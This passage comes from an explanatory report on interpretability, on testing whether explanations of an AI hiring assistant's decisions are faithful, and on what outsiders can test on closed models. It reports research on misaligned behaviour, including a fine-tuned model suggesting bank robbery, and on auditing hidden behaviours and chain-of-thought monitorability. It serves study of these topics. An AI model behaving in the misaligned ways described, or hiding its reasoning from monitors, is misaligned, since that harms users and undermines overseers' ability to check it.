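In *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI explained a tendency in one of its models rather than a single output. Researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that became more active in models trained this way, including one they call a "misaligned persona". Strengthening this feature made the model behave worse,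 and weakening it made the model behave better. This experiment is stronger evidence than the feature's label, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the behavior changed with it.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them down into components. The team now gives more weight to problems that matter within 18 months, including investigations of real incidents in which Claude did something it should not have done. These investigations address narrower questions, such as which part of the context led to a particular action, which are much closer to what the applicant wants to know.

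Lindsey also suggests that access to a model's internals may become more important. If more of the computation doesn't appear in the text, even an outsider who could read the full chain of thought would learn less from it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

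All these explanations come from the companies that own the models. Outsiders can repeat the methods on open-weight models, but not on Claude or GPT-4o unless the company gives them access, as it does with embedded assessors.

### The dispute over neurons

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders and transcoders because most of them believed that individual neurons were unreadable. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish this view, rejected it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

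Cammarata's most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as a case of arbitrary mixing, but he now thinks the faces and cars share a V shape. The neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, and round shapes inhibit it. A later revision of the essay clarifies that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

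For language models, he examined the open-weight Qwen3-32B. He counts the positive and negative directions of a neuron's activation separately, and estimates that about 90% of these directions have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend particularly on how far weak activations count and on what counts as one thing. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

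In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. That figure and the 90% figure concern different models and use different standards, and thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against comparing them directly. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a better comparison with the 2023 result. In a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70%. The sampling error is only about 2 points, so the main uncertainty is whether another person would agree that each of those neurons has one main meaning.

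Other researchers have found support for working with neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026), published nine months before the essay, reported that tracing a circuit with neurons takes no more of them than tracing it with sparse autoencoder features. Goodfire's own technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely.

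The most useful result for explaining single outputs comes from Anthropic's programme for research fellows. A neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add on a particular occasion instead of everything they ever respond to. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" for two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

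This is compatible with a neuron having several functions, as long as it performs them at different times. In the same work, changing one neuron was rarely enough to make a model get a fact wrong, because many related neurons contribute to the answer. A neuron-level explanation of the hiring assessment might therefore be very long, even if every part of it is readable. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned open-weight models, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

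The critics mostly accept that the work is good but dispute what follows from it. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. He also told Hindustan Times that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture, because a harmless-looking neuron could do something quite different when combined with another.

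I find Nanda's point about combinations stronger. If 3% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons remained unexplained, that would still be over 9,000 neurons, in a model far smaller than today's. Even a perfect label for every neuron would not be enough to explain the applicant's rejection. A neuron for career gaps could be active on every CV with a gap, including those that led to an interview, so we would need to know how the rest of the network used that neuron's output.

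### An open-weight model as a stand-in

An employer without the closed model's weights could apply these methods to an open-weight model instead. This works best for questions about language models in general, such as whether they can represent a verdict before writing the reasons. An open model is also useful for testing a method on a planted rule before trusting the method. Using one to explain why the closed model rejected this applicant is much riskier.

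Different models may be similar inside. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) reported that learned features were largely universal between models, so lessons from one might apply to others. However, the main model in that work was tiny by today's standards, and two models can both have a feature for career gaps even if only one of them penalises gaps.

Before using a stand-in, the employer should check that it responds to the same changes in the CV as the closed model does. Similar results on the original CV are not enough. Suppose the employer runs each of the four CV versions from the earlier test 100 times on each of two open-weight models. The rejection counts are invented.

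| Version of the CV | Closed model | Open model A | Open model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 79 | 62 |
| Budget experience moved to the top | 76 | 77 | 60 |
| Gap closed | 35 | 75 | 19 |
| Hobbies reworded | 79 | 80 | 61 |

Model A rejects the original CV almost exactly as often as the closed model, but its rejection rate hardly changes when the gap is removed. It must usually reject the applicant for some other reason, so studying its activations would not help explain the closed model's decisions. Model B is the better stand-in. It rejects less often overall, but closing the gap cuts its rejections by 43 points, close to the closed model's 45. The employer should then compare Model B with the closed model on gaps of different lengths and on other applicants' CVs, using the same system prompt and retrieved documents.

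Even a close match would not prove that the two models work the same way. A pocket calculator and Claude 3.5 Haiku both give 95 for 36 + 59, but only Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the rough size of the answer along a separate path. Similarly, Model B might react to the sentence about a career break while the closed model works out the gap from the dates. Deleting the sentence but keeping the dates would reveal that difference. Each such test rules out some mechanisms, but others will always fit the results.

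AuditBench tested an investigator on models that exhibited the same 14 behaviors but were trained in different ways. Averaged across tools, the investigator's success rate ranged from 51.3% with one kind of training to 22.2% with another. A method that uses a model's internals and works well on an open-weight model may therefore fail on a closed model that behaves similarly but was trained differently.

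The safest use of a stand-in is to find parts of the input that may affect the closed model's output. If relevance patching on model B gives a high score to the graduation year, the employer can change that year in the CV and run the closed model again. The explanation is then based on the closed model's behavior, so B does not need to share its mechanism.

### Is secrecy or complexity the main barrier?

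The strongest argument that secrecy is the obstacle is that the supplier already has what the employer needs to answer the applicant. The full chain of thought and the token probabilities, for example, would help show what led to the rejection and how easily it could have gone the other way. In Pando, a few words of truthful explanation improved prediction as much as the best method that used the model's internals, so the agents without them lacked information rather than better science. If models also write down less of their reasoning, as Lindsey fears, their text will reveal less, and only the companies will be able to use the remaining methods. If Cammarata is right that people could largely interpret these networks, the companies are keeping outsiders from doing so.

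The strongest argument that complexity makes models hard to explain starts with models whose weights are public. Anyone can download Llama or Qwen, but nobody can fully explain why either wrote a particular paragraph. The Pando researchers had every weight of a very small model and planted rules with at most four conditions, but on the hardest rules their best method using the model's internals predicted 61% of decisions. Anthropic has complete access to Claude, but its tracing gave satisfying insight on only a quarter of prompts. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender cómo* reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, said in 2024 that, for fundamental reasons, he does not expect anyone ever to interpret what happens inside neural networks. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a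 pioneer of interpretability research, raising the possibility that much of a network is "effectively unobservable dark matter".

I think secrecy hinders the applicant more than the limits of current methods do. An employer that moved its hiring assistant to an open-weight model could read the full reasoning, keep the same version for years and rerun the assessment from the word "limited" to see whether an interview was still likely. That would answer most of what the applicant asked. But even with all the weights, an auditor would have no current method for establishing whether the model would treat some untested kind of applicant unfairly.

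## Testing whether an explanation is correct

Suppose a consultant tells the employer that the hiring assistant rejected the applicant because of the three-year gap. The employer has no known correct answer to check this against. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who knew what influenced a model's output would not need a method for estimating it. Some datasets include passages that people marked as the evidence for an answer, but the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) notes that these datasets cover few tasks. The marked passages also show what a person found relevant, which may not be what the model used.

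Researchers therefore test an explanation indirectly, by working out what else would be true if it were correct and checking that. A wrong explanation can pass any of these tests, so it helps to know how each test can fail.

### Deletion tests

If the gap caused the rejection, the assistant should reject less often when the gap is missing, and about as often when it sees little else. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these two expectations into scores:

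$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here $x$ is the full input, $r$ is the part that the explanation names, $x \setminus r$ is everything else, and $m(\cdot)_j$ is the probability of the original output $j$. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. If the model returns only text, the share of repeated runs that produce $j$ can replace the probability.

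Suppose the assistant rejects the full CV in 80% of runs, the CV without the two sentences about the gap in 30%, and those two sentences alone in 78%. Comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.02. Both scores look good, but the sufficiency score may be misleading because the assistant would probably reject any CV that was only two sentences long. Two sentences about hobbies might score just as well, so the employer should also test random sentences of the same length.

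DeYoung and colleagues included a random ranking of words for this reason. In one of their tasks, a small network classified the findings of medical trials from written reports. One explanation method ranked words by the network's attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the network's representation of the text. This ranking matched the passages people had marked far better than a random ranking did (0.506 against 0.014). Yet deleting its top words changed the network's output no more than deleting random words. The explanation was plausible, but the test gave no evidence that it was faithful. The network was also poor at the task, so there may have been little to explain. In another task, a better network classified film reviews almost perfectly. Deleting the top words lowered the probability of its original answer by 0.187 with LIME's ranking, 0.129 with attention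 weights and 0.058 with a random ranking.

A correct explanation can also fail a deletion test. In the earlier example with two sentences, the assistant rejected the CV in 75% of runs when the CV mentioned both the gap and the short last job, and in 70% when it mentioned only one of them. If the rest of the CV stays in place, the gap scores 0.05 on comprehensiveness, which is a failure because deleting the gap barely changes the rejection rate. It also scores 0.05 on sufficiency, which is a pass because the rate barely changes when the gap is kept and the short job is deleted. When a cause gets this combination of results, the input probably contains another cause that is also nearly enough by itself.

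### Why retraining doesn't help outsiders

Deletion also produces inputs unlike the training data, as with the CVs that looked incomplete. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect on images, using a network that classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a uniform colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks of the same design, trained on photographs damaged in this way, classified 63.53% of them correctly. Most of the useful information was therefore still in the pictures, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such damage.

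One way to test an explanation method is to replace the pixels it ranks highest with a uniform colour in every training and test image, train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure how far its accuracy falls. The new network learns to ignore the uniform colour, so a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. Three widely used methods, including Integrated Gradients, did no better than a random choice of pixels. Two methods that combined many noisy estimates did far better.

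However, retraining makes the test measure which information the data contain, whereas an explanation should describe how one particular model uses that information. Hooker and colleagues also made an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative about the answer, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, deleting features in that order quickly ruined the model's accuracy, so the test made a bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held up until the deletions reached the four informative features. But all 16 features contained the same noise, and the formula that generated the data implies that the original model used the other 12 to cancel it out, even though a new model could manage without them.

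The scores can also improve when an explanation has not become more informative. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps that explanation methods produced. Blurring uses only the map itself, so it cannot add information about the model, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, seemingly because blurred maps lead to the removal of solid blocks of pixels. On photographs of birds, retrained networks were 71% accurate when half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% accurate when a random rectangle of the same area was removed. Text may have the same problem, because deleting a whole paragraph probably does more damage than deleting the same number of scattered words. The random deletions used for comparison should therefore have the same shape as the deletions based on the explanation.

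An outsider cannot run a retraining test on a closed model, because that would require the supplier's training data, with the relevant parts deleted throughout, and enough computing power to train the model again. Fine-tuning cannot replace retraining, because it starts from weights that the supplier has already trained on intact text. The employer's best option is a counterfactual edit, which changes the input without damaging it.

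### Testing the method on a network that has learned nothing

A randomised control tests the explanation method rather than a single explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined methods that highlight the pixels an image classifier supposedly relied on. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the highlighted pixels changed. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. If a method highlights the same parts of a medical scan even when the classifier was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it reveals nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

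Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps however many layers were random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model. This helps explain why people found the maps convincing, since a bird's outline looks like a good reason to call something a bird.

For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The bird was still visible in the maps after they randomised several layers, but the maps no longer matched the earlier ones in which pixels counted for or against the classification. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed the change.

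Passing this test shows only that the explanation depends on what the network has learned, not that the explanation is right. Sometimes it may not show even that dependence. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights may make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier, so a map could change because of the noise. The test result also depends on how the researchers randomise the weights.

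### Dead salmon

Language models have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for chance matches.

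The paper collects similar results from AI research, where attribution methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and some methods that change activations have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Probes can succeed on such networks because even random weights pass on information about the input. The word "awful" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, so it affects the activations in a consistent way. A probe trained on labelled film reviews can learn to associate this effect with bad reviews, even though the network has learned nothing.

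In an invented example, a researcher trains a probe to detect career gaps in CVs from a model's activations. Half the CVs have a gap, so guessing would score 50%, and the probe scores 78%. As a control, the researcher trains another probe on a network of the same design with random weights, and it scores 70%. A probe can therefore get 20 of the 28 points above chance from an untrained network, and only the other 8 come from what the model learned.

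One random network might be unusual, so the paper recommends testing many. If $k$ of $B$ random networks score at least as well as the trained one, then

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

is the p-value, which is small when random networks rarely do as well. If 3 of 100 random networks reached 78%, $p$ would be 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are the fewest that can give a value below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

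The paper applied this test to BERT, an early language model, using 100 random versions of it for comparison. Probes that predicted whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them on any layer from probes on the random versions. Probes for parts of speech passed only on the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes on Pythia-160M, a small open-weight model, estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, but probes on the last layers of the trained model still did clearly better than probes on layers with random weights.

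The information may be present even when a probe fails the control. The dates of the gap are in the CV, so a probe may extract them correctly even from a random network. In that case, the probe's success is not evidence that the model learned to recognise gaps, let alone that it uses them to reject people.

### Controls that match the claim

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether a model that explains its answer reuses the information that produced it, which Sarkar's argument about self-explanations had left open. The prompts said that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer, which made three small open-weight models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give that answer. When asked for their reasons afterwards, three of the four models in the study attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases.

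The explanation might still have used the expert's opinion without mentioning it. To find out, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that represented which answer the expert had chosen. In the most promising case, the direction predicted the expert's choice very accurately, and changing the activations along it affected the explanation more than changing them along a random direction did. But the same procedure, run on scrambled labels that contained no information about the expert's choice, found a direction whose effect was 61% to 76% as large.

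One model passed a version of the test, but the real change to its activations differed in size from the control change, which could account for the result. The study did not establish whether explanations reuse the information. A failed test rules out only one route through the network, at one place and one strength.

Suppose the employer has 400 assessments and software that looks for features of the CVs that predict rejection. It cannot randomize a closed model's weights, but it can shuffle the recommendations among the CVs and run the software again. If the software still reports a strong and sensible-looking reason, such as the applicant's choice of university, its finding on the real data deserves little trust. This test requires no extra requests to the model.

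### Planting the answer

The most direct way to get a known correct answer is to plant a rule in a model, as Pando did. Researchers can then count both the parts of the rule that an explanation method missed and the irrelevant features it reported, which no other test allows.

Zhong and colleagues trained their rules into the weights because a method might otherwise succeed by reading the rule in the prompt. They used 100,000 examples per model and about 1,000 ways of wording the inputs, so the models would not depend on the format. They kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of test inputs.

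That last check is essential because a model may ignore the rule. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a test that puts rules in the system prompt instead. The smallest of five models followed them 33.7% of the time, while the others followed them between 88.4% and 96.5% of the time. An explanation method is right to leave out a rule the model ignored, even though the supposed answer wrongly includes it.

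Researchers can also plant an effect in data rather than in a model. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tests methods for finding combinations of personal characteristics that a model treats differently than their separate effects would suggest. Its benchmark takes real answers from three models, rebuilds them from group averages, and shifts the answers for a few chosen combinations by a known amount. Some versions have no planted effect, so any combination a method reports in them is a false alarm.

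An employer can use both of the simpler approaches. It could add the instruction "reject applicants who mention sailing", confirm that the assistant obeys, and see whether its explanation method picks out sailing. It could also take 400 old recommendations, change 30 that concern applicants from one town to "reject", and see whether its software detects the pattern. Either test would reveal a method too weak to find even a crude rule.

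### Are planted rules too easy to find?

A method that finds planted rules may still miss behavior that arose in ordinary training, because narrow training can leave traces that are easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models trained on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking cakes. It compared each model's activations with those of the original model on the first few words of unrelated web pages. The differences alone often revealed the topic. When researchers added these differences to the baking model's activations, it wrote about baking even in response to unrelated requests. An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

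The test is too easy because training the models to show a particular behavior left obvious traces of it. A preference for continuous employment that a model picked up from millions of varied documents would probably be harder to detect. Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the traces, though in some cases the models then learned the intended behavior less well.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They gave small models one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They trained each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. They then tried to find the habits with four methods that use a model's internals.

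How well the explanation methods worked depended strongly on the training method, even though the models behaved alike. Habits were often harder to find when the researchers had mixed them into the model's normal training, which is closer to how real preferences arise. They were generally much harder to find when the model had learned them by imitating another model's outputs. But no training method was consistently the easiest or the hardest across habits, models and explanation methods.

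A success on a planted rule is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a natural one. A failure is more informative, since planted rules tend to be easier. But a method that fails on one version of a model may succeed on another with the same habit, so researchers should test a method on models trained in several ways before they reject or recommend it. The models in this study had only about a billion weights, so nobody yet knows how far the differences extend to leading models.

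The traces are in the activations, so they are less of a concern for methods that use only inputs and outputs. But planted rules are usually precise, while natural preferences are often vague, so a method that finds "reject anyone who mentions sailing" could still miss a slight preference for confident writing.

### When several explanations pass

More than one explanation may get a perfect score. Statisticians call a question identifiable if the available evidence can determine a unique answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. In hiring terms, the network's input is 1 if a CV has a gap and 0 if it doesn't. The network copies the input to two internal units, A and B, and rejects the applicant if either is 1.

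One researcher says that A makes the decision, another says B does, and a third says both do. A common test is to switch off everything that an explanation leaves out. A and B each produce the right decision for every CV when the other is off, so all three explanations pass. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because A alone and B alone are equally simple.

To separate them, researchers have to set a unit to a value it would not normally have. If they force A to 1 for a CV without a gap, the network rejects the applicant.

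| Explanation | Everything else switched off | A forced to 1, no gap | B forced to 1, no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Right | Right | Wrong, predicts no rejection |
| B alone | Right | Wrong, predicts no rejection | Right |
| A and B | Right | Right | Right |

Only the explanation with both units passes the test. But the test requires access to the activations, and in a large network nobody knows in advance which units to change. Someone who can only send in CVs cannot distinguish the three explanations, because all of them predict the same decision for every CV.

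Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations can pass in a slightly larger network. The network had two inputs and two inner layers of three neurons each, and it computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

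The researchers tried every part of the network that could run by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these parts as a simple logical step, and found an average of 535.8 readings per part that fitted its activations, or 45,543 in total. They also took two known procedures for XOR and searched for places where the network might carry them out. This test was stricter, because changing a step in the procedure had to have the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations. They still found 159 perfect matches, including some for both procedures.

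Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the inner layers from two neurons to five, the typical number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. The number fell when a network learned several functions at once, but the decline levelled off after four functions. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that could each make the distinction.

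These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is for most purposes, because two explanations count as different even if they describe the same procedure in different neurons, and the applicant doesn't care which neurons detected the gap. The networks were also all tiny, and a model that performs millions of tasks may have less room for alternatives. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might shrink in large models, but argue that someone would have to show this, and nobody has yet.

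### Too little evidence or too many causes

Several explanations can fit for two quite different reasons, and the employer should respond differently to each.

Tests can fail to separate explanations that make different predictions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that must choose a gender when translating "the doctor" into Spanish. In its training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that leads to the masculine form might respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or to men, which would not. Testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor could settle the question, which no sentence from the training data can do.

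The employer would have this problem if every test CV with a career gap came from an applicant over 50. The assistant might be penalising the gap or the age, and running the same CVs another thousand times would not show which. Testing a few CVs from younger applicants with gaps and older applicants without them could distinguish the two.

The second reason is that the output has more than one sufficient cause, as with the gap and the short last job. More runs would make the rejection rates more precise, but they would not make either fact the one real reason.

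*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the first situation underspecification and the second overdetermination. When someone cannot collect the evidence to resolve underspecification, the paper suggests allowing only certain kinds of explanation, such as short rules. This can be reasonable, but the limit is an assumption, and the employer should tell the applicant about it. For overdetermination, the paper recommends asking more varied questions of the model, as the experiment that forced A and B to 1 did.

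### Does an explanation have to describe the real mechanism?

Researchers disagree about what makes an explanation correct. Realists hold that a network carries out one particular computation and that a correct explanation describes it. Much mechanistic interpretability research is meant to produce such a description. Pragmatists hold that an explanation is good if people can use it to predict and control what the model does, whether or not it matches the mechanism.

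Pragmatists can point out that science often manages without a single true description. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that involve different underlying quantities but predict the same motion. Engineers can build a bridge without knowing which formulation is true. If 45,543 interpretations of a tiny network all predict its behavior, searching for the right one may be a waste of effort.

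Realists reply that explanations whose predictions match on every input tested so far can differ on the next one. An assistant that penalises employment gaps and one that penalises age would treat the employer's test CVs identically, then treat a 28-year-old returning from parental leave very differently. Lee and colleagues make the similar point that two models with identical test results can differ in how well they handle new situations. Knowing the mechanism is supposed to protect people from behaviour that no one thought to test for.

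Pragmatists answer that such a difference is itself a difference in predictions, so the remedy is to test more kinds of CV. If two explanations would make the same predictions about every CV and every change to the model, it is hard to see how choosing the wrong one could hurt anyone. Realists can accept that and still object that nobody can test every CV.

Both sides also need to test their explanations. A realist who wants the one true mechanism needs evidence that rules out the others, which is the identifiability problem again. A pragmatist who wants useful predictions still needs a control, because a method can appear useful by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes both points and takes the pragmatic side.

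The pragmatic standard is enough for the applicant, who needs to know whether the same CV without the gap would have led to an interview. The employer can test that directly. The realist standard matters more to an auditor who has to predict how the assistant will treat people unlike anyone in the tests. But the auditor cannot examine a closed model's mechanism, and so has to rely on testing as wide a range of applicants as possible.

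### Explanations that could turn out to be wrong

Several papers from 2026 argue that researchers should state explanations in a form that evidence could contradict. Lee and colleagues ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They argue that many explanations based on a model's internal features do not meet this standard. Changing a feature often affects several behaviors at once, and the same change may work on one input but not on a similar one. In one case they describe, researchers used chat-format text to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text.

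Eftekharizadeh adds that researchers should choose the control and the standard for success before they see the results, and analyse the final test data only once. Otherwise they can keep adjusting the method until a result looks good. Someone who tries 20 useless methods, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, has a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass, since $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$.

"The assistant values commitment" would not meet these standards, because almost any set of recommendations is consistent with it. A better claim is that closing a gap of more than two years will lower the rejection rate by at least 20 percentage points for most applicants, while rewording their hobbies will change it by less than 5. The employer can test this claim on 30 CVs it has not used before. If the claim fails for most of them, the gap may still explain this applicant's rejection, but the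 assistant does not apply that rule generally.

### What a closed model lets outsiders test

The tests require very different levels of access. The table includes two tests from the discussion of self-explanations: checking whether an explanation helps people predict new outputs, and checking whether a chain of thought mentions a planted hint.

| Test | Access needed | Possible on a closed model? |
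|---|---|---|
| Deletion or natural edits, judged by the text | Sending inputs and reading outputs | Yes, with many repeated runs |
| Deletion, judged by the probability of the original text | Probabilities for every token of that text | Rarely |
| Deletion with retraining | Training data and the means to train the model again | No |
| Control with random weights | The model's design, and the ability to run it with new weights | No |
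| Control with shuffled recommendations | Saved inputs and outputs | Yes |
| Rule planted in the prompt | Control of the system prompt | Yes for the employer, no for the applicant |
| Rule trained into the model | Fine-tuning | On some models, and only for methods that need no inside access |
| Predicting outputs for new inputs | Sending inputs and reading outputs | Yes |
| Hint test on the chain of thought | The full chain of thought | No, since outsiders get a summary at most |
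| Changing activations to separate mechanisms | Reading and changing activations | No |

Outsiders can therefore do fairly well at testing claims about how the input affects the output, but they can hardly test claims about what happens inside the model. Secrecy prevents them from both producing and checking such explanations. If the supplier told the employer that a feature called "gaps in a timeline" had caused the rejection, the employer could close the gap and see whether the recommendation changed. It could not test whether the supplier's method would have reported an equally convincing feature in a network with random weights. Only the supplier, or an assessor with inside access, could run that test, so the employer should ask for its result along with the explanation.

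## Judging explanations with people and with AI models

Even if an explanation passes tests on the model, the applicant may misunderstand it, or the manager who approves rejections may trust it too much. The easiest check is to ask people whether the explanation is good, but their answers measure only its plausibility.

### Why approval is not evidence of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers cannot see whether an explanation is faithful. They also reject judging faithfulness by whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it. They imagine a system that classifies texts and highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, so their decisions would improve even though every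 highlight was random.

The hiring assistant could have a milder form of this flaw. Its reasons might be detailed when its recommendation is sound and vague when it is not. A manager could then learn to overrule recommendations that come with vague reasons, and would choose better candidates even if none of the reasons were true. This would not help the applicant, who needs the true reason.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

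In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory measured how often papers on explainable AI include any test with people. They searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 also contained terms such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". The team read these, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the other 237 had tested their method on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254. A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives the number as 126, which is also 0.7%.

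The true share is probably higher. A paper that mentions its participants only in the main text would not have reached the reviewers, and some of the 18,254 papers may not propose an explanation method. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found about one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences included a test with users. They add that even if their own figure were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would have tested their methods on people.

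Many of the tests were also weak. Some asked participants little more than "Do you think this is explainable – yes or no?", which measures only plausibility. Others compared the new method with an obviously bad explanation, such as one with grammatical errors. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part.

### What explanations do to readers

Most experiments with people test whether an explanation helps them tell a right answer from a wrong one. The manager needs this help more than the applicant does, because the manager has to decide whether to follow the recommendation.

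Early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but in those studies the AI did better alone than with a person. In one, people recognised fake hotel reviews 51% of the time by themselves and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) therefore used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Its 1,626 participants classified beer and book reviews or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

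Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time without explanations and 88% with the simplest kind. On both the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, these simplest explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, the explanations helped people even when the AI was wrong.

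Length alone can make an explanation more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated how likely a model's answer was to be right. One experiment compared long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, with short ones and with bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in the answer when the text was longer.

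Longer explanations did not help people recognise errors. The researchers measured the chance that a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements. The models' own probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information that the explanations did not convey. People did better when the wording matched the model's confidence, for example when low-confidence answers included "I am not sure". An employer without token probabilities could do something similar by telling the manager how many of 100 runs recommended rejection.

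In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested the kinds of explanation that chatbot users see today. They gave school leavers problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers that were too hard for most of them to check. Each group had 25 people, and each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
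|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
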